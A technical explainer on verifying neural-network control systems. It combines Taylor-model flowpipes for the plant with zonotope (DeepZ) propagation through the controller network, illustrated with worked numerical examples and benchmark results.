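# Combining Taylor-model reachability for the plant with zonotope analysis of a neural-network controller

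## The closed loop, reachable sets and the two set representations

A neural-network control system is a physical system that takes its control inputs from a neural network. For example, the network might set a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. Reachability analysis computes an enclosure of every state that the system can reach from a set of allowed starting states. If the enclosure contains no collision, no allowed starting state leads to one. Engineers commonly test these systems by simulation, which can't give this guarantee because a car can start from infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, and simulation covers only the ones that somebody tried.

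The physical part and the network need different mathematics. The physical part follows a differential equation, whose solutions curve smoothly over time, while the network alternates matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions, often across hundreds of neurons. Verifiers for differential equations often use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval added. Verifiers for networks often use zonotopes, which are convex, symmetric shapes defined by a centre and a list of vectors. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) combines the two. The package ClosedLoopReachability.jl, part of the open-source toolbox JuliaReach, implements the method.

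### The sampled loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled. Its state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and its input u is a list of m numbers, such as a commanded acceleration. The ordinary differential equation x' = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes. The loop queries the neural-network controller every τ seconds, where τ is called the control period, and holds the input constant until the next query.

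Two further functions connect the plant to the network. The function p2c (plant to controller) turns the plant's state into the vector that the network N expects, and c2p (controller to plant) turns the network's output into the plant's input. At time kτ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the new input is therefore

uₖ = c2p(N(p2c(x(kτ)))).

Write ξ(t, x₀, u₀) for the state that the plant reaches after time t if it starts at x₀ and the input stays at u₀. Over the next control period the trajectory is

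x(t) = ξ(t − kτ, x(kτ), uₖ), for kτ < t ≤ (k+1)τ.

In a common benchmark for adaptive cruise control, the plant's six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of a leading car and of the car that the network controls. The network takes five inputs, so the connecting function p2c returns the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the controlled car's own speed, the distance between the cars and the difference between their speeds. In the unicycle benchmark, which models a wheeled vehicle, p2c returns the state unchanged, while c2p subtracts 20 from each of the network's two outputs. All of these functions are affine maps (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant), which a verifier can handle easily.

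Schilling and colleagues simplify the model by assuming that the network computes its output instantaneously and that each starting state and input give exactly one trajectory. They also leave out random or unknown disturbances to keep the presentation simple, and note that the extension is standard. The unicycle benchmark does include a small unknown disturbance, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, on the vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof covers only disturbances that stay constant during the run.

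Holding the input constant can also change the verification result. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly friendly competition among verifiers for such systems. One of the four tools, immrax, cannot yet model the hold and assumes that the network updates the input continuously. On a single pendulum with a control period of 0.05 seconds, the other three tools prove that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range of angles in time. Under continuous feedback the controller fails, and a simulation from one corner of the initial set misses the range. Both results can be right because the held input and the continuous input give different closed-loop systems.

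### Reachable sets and what they can prove

Let X₀ be the set of allowed initial states. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can reach at time t from a state in X₀, and the reachable set over a time span is the union of these sets for all times in the span. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a given state is reachable, even for nonlinear dynamical systems without a neural network. Verifiers therefore compute an overapproximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the whole reachable set but may also contain other points. They usually compute it for one short time interval after another, and the resulting chain of sets, which encloses all trajectories over the time span, is called a flowpipe.

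We can use an overapproximation to answer two kinds of question. One is whether the system always avoids a set of bad states Y. If the flowpipe and Y don't intersect, this is proved, because the flowpipe contains every real trajectory. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, the leading car brakes, and for five seconds the gap must stay at or above a safe distance that grows with the following car's speed. Requiring the system to stay inside a safe region is the same question, with Y as everything outside the region.

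In a must-reach question, every trajectory should arrive in a target set Y. The verifier has to show that the whole overapproximation for some time, or some time span, lies inside Y. Overlap with Y is not enough, since the overlapping part may contain only some of the trajectories, or only extra points that no trajectory reaches. The test is stricter than the question requires, so it can fail on a correct controller whose trajectories all visit Y at different moments but are never all inside it together.

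Passing either test proves the property being checked, but failing is inconclusive. For example, the set of all states is a valid overapproximation of any reachable set, but it is too large to prove anything. When a flowpipe intersects a bad set, the intersection may contain part of a real trajectory or only points added by the overapproximation, and we can't tell which from the flowpipe alone.

A proof can fail even when the controller is correct, as happened with the unicycle. The vehicle must reach a small target box within ten seconds, and simulations enter the box only at the last moment. In the first attempt by Schilling and colleagues, the computed set lay inside the target for three of the four state variables, but for the vertical coordinate it extended slightly below the lower limit of −0.2. They then split the initial set into 24 smaller boxes and analysed each one separately,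 and the union of the results lay inside the target. The plant, the network and the initial states were unchanged, so the first attempt failed only because the enclosure was too loose.

In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach could not prove that a twelve-variable quadrotor reaches its target altitude and stays there, although simulations looked correct. It succeeded only when the initial set was made 100 times narrower along six of the state variables. Two other tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved the property for the full set, so JuliaReach's failure did not show a fault in the quadrotor. Simulations of a spacecraft-docking benchmark also look correct, but no tool has proved the required property or found a violation.

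To show that a controller is wrong, a verifier must prove that at least one real trajectory violates the requirement. JuliaReach does this by running the same set-based analysis from a single initial point, which produces a thin tube around one trajectory. If the whole tube lies in the forbidden region at some moment, so does the trajectory inside it, and the violation is certain despite rounding errors and other approximations. For one controller of a double pendulum, JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value of every state variable and found a violation within eighteen control periods. Sasaki and colleagues therefore record each result as verified, falsified or unknown.

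### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to compute with sets is to replace every number with an interval. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference is [a − d, b − c]. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. The quotient is the product of [a, b] and [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain zero. A computer rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so the result is still guaranteed to contain the exact interval despite limited precision. An interval for each coordinate of a state gives a box.

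Interval arithmetic is quick and always sound, but it can overestimate badly for two reasons. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) illustrates one of them with the function x/(1 + x) for x in [1, 2]. Its true range is [1/2, 2/3], but interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and returns [1/3, 1], which is four times as wide. It treats the x in the numerator and the x in the denominator as if they could take different values. Rewriting the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs only once, gives the exact range. This kind of overestimation is called dependency loss. It happens when a computation treats related quantities as independent, so the computed set includes results from combinations that can never occur.

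The other source of error is geometric. The equations x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ describe a frictionless oscillator. Their solutions move in circles, so a set of starting states simply rotates. After a time of π/4, a square has turned by 45 degrees, and a box that encloses it has twice its area. If the verifier continues from that box and draws a new one after each eighth of a turn, the area doubles every time. After a full turn, the true set is back where it began, but the box covers 256 times the original area. This build-up of error is called the wrapping effect. It comes from repeatedly enclosing the set in a shape that does not fit it, and it can occur even when the dynamics are linear and no variable is repeated.

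### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a vector of polynomials p, a box D over which their variables range, and a box Δ called the remainder. It represents p plus an unknown error in Δ. *LazySets.jl* (Forets and Schilling, 2021), an article on JuliaReach's library for set computations, informally describes a Taylor model as an interval tube around a polynomial. The order of a Taylor model is the highest degree its polynomials may have. Implementations commonly rescale the variables so that each ranges over [−1, 1].

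A Taylor model in one variable s in [−1, 1] might have the polynomial 3s − 0.5s² and the remainder [−0.1, 0.1]. The polynomial increases from −3.5 to 2.5 over this domain, so the Taylor model covers the values from −3.6 to 2.6. Interval arithmetic on the same expression gives the looser range [−3.6, 3.1], because it allows the two terms to take their extreme values at different values of s. This loss occurs only when a verifier computes a range. While the verifier adds, multiplies and integrates the polynomials symbolically, it preserves the terms' shared dependence on s and uses interval arithmetic only for the small remainder and any terms above the chosen order.

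Taylor's theorem supplies such models for smooth functions. For the exponential function on the domain from −ln 2 to ln 2, the terms up to degree two are 1 + x + x²/2. The omitted part is x³/6 times a value of the exponential function that is at most 2. Its absolute value is therefore at most 0.112, so the remainder is [−0.112, 0.112]. A higher order usually gives a smaller remainder. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan take the function x₁e^(−x₂) + 2x₂ sin(x₁), with both variables in [−1, 1]. They give the remainder as [−1, 1] at order 3 and [−0.1, 0.1] at order 4, which adds two terms.

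Taylor models suit differential equations because the sets that arise are curved. For example, vehicles that leave one point at the same speed with slightly different headings lie on an arc of a circle a second later. Polynomials in the heading can follow this arc closely. For a heading θ near zero, the two coordinates are close to 1 − θ²/2 and θ − θ³/6, up to scale. A box or any other convex set that contains the arc must also contain the region between the arc and its chord. The solution also depends smoothly on the starting state whenever f is smooth, so a verifier can write the state at a later time as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus a remainder. The wrapping effect then acts mainly on the remainder, because the polynomial part needs no new enclosure after each step.

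Taylor models are harder to apply to neural networks because the usual construction needs a function with as many derivatives as the order requires. ReLU, the most common activation function, returns its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so it has no derivative at zero. A verifier can still enclose ReLU around zero with a polynomial and a remainder, but it has to do so for every neuron whose input might be positive or negative, and a single layer can have hundreds of them.

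### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators. It contains every point of the form

c + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₚgₚ,

where each factor sⱼ ranges over [−1, 1] independently of the others. A box is the special case with one generator along each axis. The number of generators divided by the dimension is the order of the zonotope, a different use of the word from the order of a Taylor model.

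A two-dimensional example from Schilling and colleagues has centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). With four generators in two dimensions, the zonotope has order 2. The first coordinate can deviate from 2 by at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the second from 1.5 by at most 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.4. The smallest enclosing box is therefore [0.8, 3.2] × [0.1, 2.9], with an area of 6.72. The zonotope is a slanted polygon with an area of 4.84, about 72 percent of the box. The areas differ because the first two generators each move both coordinates at once, which creates a linear relation between the coordinates that the box does not preserve.

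An affine map z ↦ Wz + b takes a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators Wg₁, …, Wgₚ. Rotation is such a map, so a zonotope would pass through the oscillator example without any wrapping. A network layer also applies such a map, with weights W and bias b, before its activation function. The verifier has to add extra points only for the activation function, and processing a layer takes roughly as much computation as a matrix product. Zonotopes therefore scale to networks of the size that control applications use.

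A zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, so it can enclose a curved set but cannot match it exactly. For example, the arc of points (s, s²) for s in [−1, 1] has ends (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Any zonotope that contains both ends also contains (0, 1), which is not on the arc. Nonlinear plants often produce curved sets like this one.

The two representations overlap in the linear case. Chen and colleagues show that a zonotope is a Taylor model of order 1 with one polynomial variable for each generator, and Forets and Schilling note that a linear Taylor model converts exactly to a zonotope. If the polynomials contain nonlinear terms, the zonotope only encloses the Taylor model's set. How a verifier converts in each direction, and how much precision it loses, depends on details such as the number of variables the differential equation solver allows.

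### The link between state and input

Taylor models and zonotopes can both track how the input depends on the state, but this dependence can be lost when one analysis uses the other's result. An example is the one-variable plant x' = u with the controller u = −0.5x, a control period of one second, and an initial state anywhere in [−1, 1]. The input stays constant during the period, so the state after one second is x + u, where x is the initial state.

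With a symbolic variable s in [−1, 1], the state is x = s and the input is u = −0.5s, so the new state x + u = 0.5s lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose instead that the verifier passes the range of x to a separate tool for the controller, which returns only the correct range of u, [−0.5, 0.5]. The tool for the plant then has to allow every pair of an x in [−1, 1] and a u in [−0.5, 0.5]. This includes x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the controller returns u = −0.5 at x = 1. The computed range for the new state is [−1.5, 1.5], three times as wide as the true range, even though each tool was exact on its own part.

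The error compounds with each control period. After ten periods, the true range has halved each time to about [−0.001, 0.001], while the computed range has grown by half each time to about [−58, 58]. The computed sets therefore make a stabilizing controller look unstable. Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes does not fix this on its own, because each box widens at the same rate around its own trajectory.

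Real systems are less extreme than the toy, and a verifier need not discard as much. The mechanism is the same, though, and Schilling and colleagues say it is why chaining two off-the-shelf tools, one for the differential equation and one for the network, often yields sets too loose to be useful. Their method converts more carefully. In each control period it turns the Taylor model of the state into a zonotope before the network analysis, then turns the network's output zonotope back into a Taylor model before the plant analysis. Over the unicycle's ten seconds, with a control period of 0.2 seconds, it converts 50 times in each direction. Each conversion can add extra points or drop a relation between variables, and the next period starts from the result.

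The alternative is to carry polynomials, or at least linear relations to the state, through the network, so that the control input remains an expression in the same symbolic variables as the state. This preserves the cancellation in x + u, but the verifier must maintain such an expression for every neuron and bound the approximation error of every activation function. How much precision does a verifier lose by switching representations twice in every control period, and how much computation and what restrictions on the network are needed to avoid switching?

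## Taylor-model flowpipes for the plant

At the start of a control period, the verifier has a Taylor model of the plant's state and an enclosure of the input that the network returned. It must enclose every state that the plant can pass through in the next τ seconds. The states at the end of the period need the tightest enclosure, because the network receives them next. A validated integrator is a differential-equation solver that computes such an enclosure, accounting for rounding errors. It usually divides the control period into shorter time steps and repeats the procedure in each one.

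### Control inputs as extra state variables

Integrators normally expect a differential equation in the state alone, while the plant x' = f(x, u) also has an input. Because the input stays constant during a control period, Schilling and colleagues add the m input variables to the state and give each of them the derivative zero. The integrator then solves an ordinary problem in n + m variables. For example, the plant x' = −x² + u becomes the pair x' = −x² + u and u' = 0. From the starting values x₀ and u₀, its solution begins

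x(t) = x₀ + (u₀ − x₀²)t + (x₀³ − x₀u₀)t² + …

The product x₀u₀ appears because the effect of the input depends on the state. A polynomial in both variables preserves this dependence.

The alternative is to replace u with an interval wherever it occurs in f. Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, uses this method for disturbances and proves that it is sound even for those that vary continuously over time, which a variable with zero derivative can't represent. However, the interval has no relation to the state, and Chen notes that separate variables can give a tighter result but make the polynomials larger.

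### One integration step

As an example, the plant x' = −x² has no input and starts anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], and we follow it for 0.1 seconds. We write the initial state as x(0) = 1 + 0.1s, where s is a symbolic variable in [−1, 1]. Unlike most plants, this one has a closed-form solution, x(t) = x(0)/(1 + x(0)t), so we can compare the computed enclosure with it. At 0.1 seconds the exact state is close to 0.9091 + 0.0826s − 0.00075s².

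The integrator first writes the solution as a power series in time, x₀ + x₁t + x₂t² and so on. *Taylor's method*, a documentation page for the Julia package TaylorIntegration.jl, derives the coefficients by comparing powers of t on both sides of the differential equation. The coefficient of tᵏ⁺¹ in x(t) equals the coefficient of tᵏ in f(x(t)), divided by k + 1. The coefficients are numbers for a single starting state and polynomials in s for a set of starting states. TaylorIntegration.jl's *Jet transport* describes this extension to sets. The user fixes the highest degree in s, and the integrator drops all terms above it.

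In the example, x₁ is −x₀², and x₂ is half of −2x₀x₁, which equals x₀³. The full expression for x₀³ is 1 + 0.3s + 0.03s² + 0.001s³, and a degree-2 model drops the last term. Up to t⁴, the coefficients are:

| Power of t | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.1s |
| t | −1 − 0.2s − 0.01s² |
| t² | 1 + 0.3s + 0.03s² |
| t³ | −1 − 0.4s − 0.06s² |
| t⁴ | 1 + 0.5s + 0.1s² |

Call this polynomial p(s, t). It omits all powers of t above the fourth and all powers of s above the second, so the integrator needs a remainder that covers the omitted part. It finds one with the Picard operator, which turns a function g into the function

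x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(r)) dr.

The solution of the differential equation is the function that this operator leaves unchanged. If the operator maps every continuous function within a distance R of p to a function that is also within R of p, Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one of them is the solution. This check also proves that a solution exists for the whole step. The solution of x' = x² starting from 1 grows to infinity at t = 1, so the check can't succeed on a step that reaches that time.

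Suppose the integrator tries R = 0.001. Any function within this distance of p can be written as p + e, with e between −0.001 and 0.001, and the operator integrates −(p + e)² = −p² − 2pe − e². The −p² part gives back p, apart from dropped terms that add up to at most 0.000034. Since p never exceeds 1.1, the terms with e contribute at most 0.1 × (2 × 1.1 × 0.001 + 0.001²), or about 0.00022. The results therefore stay within 0.00026 of p, which is less than 0.001, so the check succeeds.

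The smaller distance is also a valid remainder, so the integrator can apply the operator again. The next two passes give about 0.00009 and 0.000055, and the sequence levels off near 0.000044. The true error at 0.1 seconds is at most 0.000012. Chen's algorithm stops refining when a pass no longer improves the remainder much. It also stores the interval bounds that depend only on p, because p stays the same in every pass. On a jet-engine model with Taylor models of order 11, this reduced the running time from 312.6 to 47.3 seconds.

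The check can fail if the step is too long. In the example, each pass multiplies the previous remainder by about 0.22, which is the step length times 2 × 1.1. With a step of 0.5 seconds, the factor would be 1.1, so the operator would return a wider tube than it started from, whatever the value of R, and the integrator would have to shorten the step.

### Degree 1 against degree 2

A degree-1 model of the same step keeps only the constant and linear terms in s, so the curvature moves into the remainder. The dropped terms add up to as much as 0.00126. The first attempt, with R = 0.001, fails because the operator returns a wider tube of about ±0.0015. The integrator then has to enlarge the trial remainder. With R = 0.002, the operator returns ±0.0017, the check succeeds, and refinement reduces the remainder to ±0.00162.

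| Model | Polynomial at 0.1 s | Remainder | Range of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.9091 + 0.0826s − 0.00075s² + … | none | [0.8257, 0.9910] |
| Degree 1 | 0.9091 + 0.08265s | ±0.00162 | [0.8248, 0.9934] |
| Degree 2 | 0.9091 + 0.08265s − 0.00075s² | ±0.000044 | [0.8256, 0.9911] |

The degree-1 remainder is about 37 times as large, although the range is only 2 percent wider than the exact one. The range understates the difference between the models because later steps can combine and cancel terms in s but can only bound a remainder. The curvature term grows with the square of the initial interval's width, so an initial interval of [0.8, 1.2] would make it four times as large. Splitting the initial set in half would divide the term by four on each half.

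One of Chen's experiments compares order-5 Taylor models with VNODE-LP, an interval-based integrator, on a predator-prey model. The two populations start within 0.05 of 5 and 2. After four time units, VNODE-LP's interval for the prey was 2.7 times as wide as the one from Taylor models. When the starting intervals were twice as wide, VNODE-LP failed and the Taylor models still gave a result. The Taylor models were slower, taking 8.9 seconds against less than one for VNODE-LP. For a single starting point, VNODE-LP was faster and gave tighter bounds, so the polynomials help when there is a set of initial states.

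### Taylor-model reach sets

Each step produces a Taylor-model reach set. Schilling and colleagues define this as one Taylor model in time for each state variable, all over the same time interval, with coefficients that are polynomials in the symbolic variables. The table of coefficients above, together with its remainder and the time interval [0, 0.1], is a reach set for a one-variable plant.

Substituting a number for t gives an ordinary Taylor model in the symbolic variables. At t = 0.1 the example becomes 0.9091 + 0.08265s − 0.00075s² with remainder ±0.000044. If the control period ends there, the verifier converts this Taylor model to a zonotope for the network. Otherwise the Taylor model is the initial set of the next step.

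Substituting an interval for t encloses all states during that interval, as a safety check requires, but the dependency loss from the previous section then applies to time. For s = 0, the state falls from 1 to about 0.909 during the step, but interval arithmetic on 1 − t + t² − t³ + t⁴ gives [0.899, 1.0101]. The JuliaIntervals package *TaylorModels.jl* has a function that reduces this loss by dividing the time interval into pieces and evaluating each one separately. The network uses the state only at the sampling instant, where t is a number and this loss doesn't occur.

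### TMJets and its settings

JuliaReach's integrator for nonlinear plants is TMJets, an adaptation of the one in TaylorModels.jl. The documentation of JuliaReach describes two versions, TMJets21a and TMJets21b, which use different integration routines but take the same settings:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| orderT | 8 | highest power of time |
| orderQ | 2 | highest degree in the symbolic variables |
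| abstol | 10⁻¹⁰ | tolerance that determines the step length |
| adaptive | true | lower the tolerance and retry when a step fails validation |
| minabstol | 10⁻²⁹ | lowest tolerance to try |
| maxsteps | 2000 | largest number of steps |

The tolerance limits the last term of the time series. If the series ends with x_K t^K, the rule in *Taylor's method* allows a step h of at most (abstol/|x_K|)^(1/K). In the example, the coefficient of t⁸ is close to 1 for s = 0, so the default settings allow steps of up to about 0.056 seconds, and the 0.1-second period takes at least two steps. Because of the exponent 1/K, a tolerance a hundred times smaller shortens the step only by a factor of 1.8.

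The remainder, not the absolute tolerance, bounds the error of the enclosure. A loose tolerance gives longer steps with larger remainders, or steps that fail the check, but the enclosure stays sound either way. When a step fails and the adaptive setting is on, TMJets lowers the tolerance, which shortens the step, and tries again. At the lowest default tolerance, the example's step would be about 0.0002 seconds.

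Chen's tool Flow* also adapts the step length, but the user first specifies the largest acceptable remainder. Flow* tries a step 10 percent longer than the last one and halves it until the remainder passes the check. On a chemical-reaction model called the Brusselator, this took 4.7 seconds against 15.9 with a fixed step, and the final interval for the first variable was 18 percent wider. On the chaotic Lorenz system it saved proportionally less time, taking 522 seconds against 767, and the interval was 56 percent wider. Longer steps can thus reduce precision a lot when the plant magnifies small errors.

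### How remainders grow

Every step adds error to the remainder through dropped terms and rounding, and the arithmetic also enlarges existing error. When an integrator multiplies two Taylor models, it multiplies each remainder by the range of the other polynomial, so large polynomial values magnify the remainders.

The way a step handles the remainder from the previous one matters even more. The simplest method adds the old remainder to the initial value in the Picard operator. The new remainder then contains the old one, so it can never shrink. In the example, an incoming remainder of ±r grows to about ±1.28r in 0.1 seconds, although the plant's own dynamics shrink a small initial difference to about 0.83 of its size. The integrator doesn't capture this contraction because the check bounds the error's effect on x' by the error's size alone, without using the fact that a positive error makes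 the state fall faster.

Chen's algorithm instead computes the step for an exact starting state, then substitutes the incoming Taylor model, with its remainder, into the result. The old remainder passes through the polynomial, which contains the factor of 0.83. In one of Chen's examples, a remainder of ±0.5 shrinks to ±0.25 in a single step, although the step adds its own error of ±0.1.

With several state variables, the remainder is also subject to the wrapping effect, because the integrator encloses it in a new box after every step.

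### Remedies inside the integrator

Shrink wrapping, which Makino and Berz introduced, removes the remainder by slightly enlarging the polynomial part. The degree-2 model in the example has the remainder ±0.000044. The polynomial alone would cover the same states if s ranged over an interval 0.055 percent longer. Rescaling that interval to [−1, 1] gives a model of about 0.9091 + 0.0827s − 0.00075s² with no remainder.

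Shrink wrapping can make later results tighter even though it enlarges the set. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, gives an example with the Taylor model x ± δ, where x ranges over [−1, 1]. For δ = 0.1, squaring it by Taylor-model multiplication gives x² ± 0.21, with the range [−0.21, 1.21]. If shrink wrapping first replaces the model with 1.1x, the square has the range [0, 1.21]. The error is now part of the x term, so the multiplication can use the fact that both factors are the same.

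Bünger also found that the theorem behind the original shrink-wrapping method was wrong. Makino and Berz multiplied the polynomial's values by a factor slightly above 1, and Bünger gives counterexamples in which the enlarged set misses points it should contain. The corrected method, which TaylorModels.jl implements, stretches the domain of the variables instead. This method works best when the polynomial is nearly linear. It also has to invert the linear part, so a set that is almost flat in some direction can require a large enlargement. In that case, Bünger suggests enclosing the set in a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which loses the set's curvature. According to Bünger, the evidence that shrink wrapping helps is numerical, and a complete error analysis is still missing.

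A second function in TaylorModels.jl moves most of the remainder into the constant and linear coefficients. JuliaIntervals attributes this method to Chen and colleagues. Both techniques preserve the set of states that a Taylor model covers, but they change which value of s stands for which state. As a result, the polynomial no longer gives the exact path from a particular initial state, which doesn't matter if the verifier only needs the set.

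Preconditioning writes the state at the start of each step as c + Ay, where c is a centre, A is an invertible matrix and each component of y lies in [−1, 1]. This keeps the numbers in the polynomials small. When Chen multiplies two order-2 Taylor models whose variable ranges over [2, 4], the product has a remainder 413 wide. Shifting the variable to [−1, 1] first reduces that width to 22.8. The matrix can also follow the plant's rotation, so that the axes of the remainder box turn with the states, which reduces the wrapping effect.

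### The number of monomials

A polynomial in n variables of degree at most k can have C(n + k, k) terms, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The input variables count towards n. For three of the benchmark plants that Schilling and colleagues use, the largest possible number of terms is:

| Plant | State + input variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
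| Single pendulum | 2 + 1 | 4 | 10 | 35 | 165 |
| Cruise control | 6 + 1 | 8 | 36 | 330 | 6,435 |
| Airplane | 12 + 6 | 19 | 190 | 7,315 | 1,562,275 |

Many coefficients are zero in practice, and an integrator can remove others. Flow* drops any term whose values all lie below a chosen threshold and adds its range to the remainder, which saves time but reduces precision.

The formula also explains why TMJets has separate settings for time and for the symbolic variables. With the default settings, each of the airplane's state variables needs nine time coefficients of up to 190 terms each, or 1,710 in all. A single polynomial of degree 8 in time and the 18 symbolic variables could have 2,220,075 terms. Raising orderT from 8 to 10 adds 380 terms per state variable, while raising orderQ from 2 to 3 adds 10,260. A high order in time is therefore practical for large plants, but the degree in the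 symbolic variables usually has to stay low.

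## Zonotope propagation through the network

At each sampling instant, the verifier has a zonotope that encloses the plant's possible states and must compute a set that contains every output the network could return for them. JuliaReach does this with DeepZ, which propagates the zonotope through the network one layer at a time. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) to prove that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's predicted class.

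### One layer

Write the generators of the incoming zonotope as the columns of a matrix G. The affine part of a layer is exact, and with weights W it turns G into WG. Each row of the result belongs to one neuron and gives its value as

z = c₀ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_q s_q,

where c₀ is a number, a₁ to a_q are the entries of the row, and s₁ to s_q are symbolic variables in [−1, 1]. All neurons in the layer share these variables, so the zonotope records how their values depend on each other.

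The neuron's range [l, u] extends from c₀ by |a₁| + … + |a_q| in each direction. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves the row unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it sets the row to zero. Both results are exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. ReLU then returns z for some states and zero for others, and no linear expression in the symbolic variables can match it on all of them.

### The ReLU band

DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU in a band between two parallel lines of slope λ. The height of the band depends on the gap ReLU(z) − λz. For a slope between 0 and 1, the gap is zero at z = 0 and grows towards both ends of the range, reaching −λl at l and (1 − λ)u at u. The band must cover every gap from zero to the larger of these two values. A steeper slope increases the gap at l and reduces the gap at u, so the band is lowest when the two are equal. This gives

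λ = u/(u − l).

The height of the band is then −ul/(u − l). If μ is half of that height, the neuron's output lies in λz + μ ± μ, which DeepZ writes as

λz + μ + με, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε is a new symbolic variable in [−1, 1]. In the zonotope, DeepZ multiplies the neuron's row by λ, adds μ to its centre and appends a column with μ in that row and zeros elsewhere. Each unstable neuron therefore adds one generator.

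For a neuron with the range [−1, 3], λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375. The band runs from 2.25 to 3 at z = 3 and from −0.75 to 0 at z = −1, although ReLU never returns a negative number. This widens the neuron's output range from [0, 3] to [−0.75, 3] but keeps the output linearly related to z.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, bound the sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs in [0, 1]. The first neuron is stable and adds no generator. The second neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1], and they enclose its output in a band twice as high as necessary, which gives the output range [0, 3] for the sum. A band of minimum height gives [0, 2.5], and the true range is [0, 2].

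Singh and colleagues also protect the result against rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth functions whose slope rises to a maximum and then falls. On a range [l, u], the slope is therefore never smaller than the lower of the two end slopes, f'(l) and f'(u), and DeepZ uses this lower value as λ. The difference f(z) − λz then never decreases from l to u, so it stays between its values at the two ends. The output becomes λz + μ₁ + μ₂ε, with

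μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) and μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)).

For tanh on [−1, 1], the linear enclosure is 0.42z ± 0.342. A sigmoid or tanh neuron adds a generator whenever its input range is more than a single point.

Singh and colleagues show that this band has the smallest area among those that keep the output between f(l) and f(u). Without that condition, a band with slope 0.76 can enclose tanh on [−1, 1] with an error of only ±0.082, about a quarter of DeepZ's, but the output could then reach 0.84 when the true maximum is 0.76. DeepZ keeps the range exact but loses part of the dependence between the neuron's input and output. The range may matter more for a classifier, but for a controller the dependence matters as well.

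### What the output still shares with the state

The network N(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], shows the link. The inputs can serve as symbolic variables themselves. Both neurons have the range [−2, 2], so λ and μ are 0.5, and DeepZ replaces the neurons as follows:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) → 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₁

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) → 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₂

The output is the difference, x₂ + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. Its range is [−2, 2], which is also the true range of the network.

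Suppose the plant subtracts this output from x₂ during the control period. In the expression x₂ − N(x), the x₂ terms cancel and leave −0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, which lies in [−1, 1]. This is again the true range, because at x₁ = 1 the network returns 2x₂ and the new value is −x₂, which covers all of [−1, 1]. A verifier that treats the state and the output as independent subtracts [−2, 2] from [−1, 1] and gets [−3, 3].

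The generators of the inputs and the output show where the link is stored:

| | x₁ | x₂ | ε₁ | ε₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output N(x) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

To bound x₂ − N(x), the verifier subtracts the third row from the second and adds up the absolute values of the differences, which gives 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. JuliaReach's *Zonotopes (AbstractZonotope)* gives the same rule for any linear combination of coordinates. The rule works here because both rows use the same column for x₂.

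If the network analysis passes on only the set of outputs, the plant analysis receives the third row without the column labels. The generators 1, 0.5 and −0.5 describe the interval [−2, 2], but so does a single generator of length 2, so the fact that the first of the three belongs to x₂ cannot be recovered from the set. For a network with several outputs, the output zonotope still relates the outputs to each other, but no longer to the state. Schilling and colleagues use the network analysis this way, as an almost black-box procedure that takes a zonotope and returns a zonotope.

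Even with the link, the expression overapproximates the network's output. When x₂ is zero, both neurons receive x₁ and the output is always zero, but the expression allows anything from −1 to 1. The two activation errors cancel in the real network, but DeepZ gives each its own symbolic variable, so the expression doesn't capture the cancellation.

Other verifiers use the shared variables directly. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes the input and output sets as two shadows of one cube, whose axes are the symbolic variables. In its example, the first output of a small network is 1 + 0.5s₁ − 0.5s₂, where s₁ and s₂ also define the input. If outputs of at least 1.5 are unsafe, any unsafe input must satisfy s₁ − s₂ ≥ 1. Only an eighth of the input square does, so the verifier can discard the rest.

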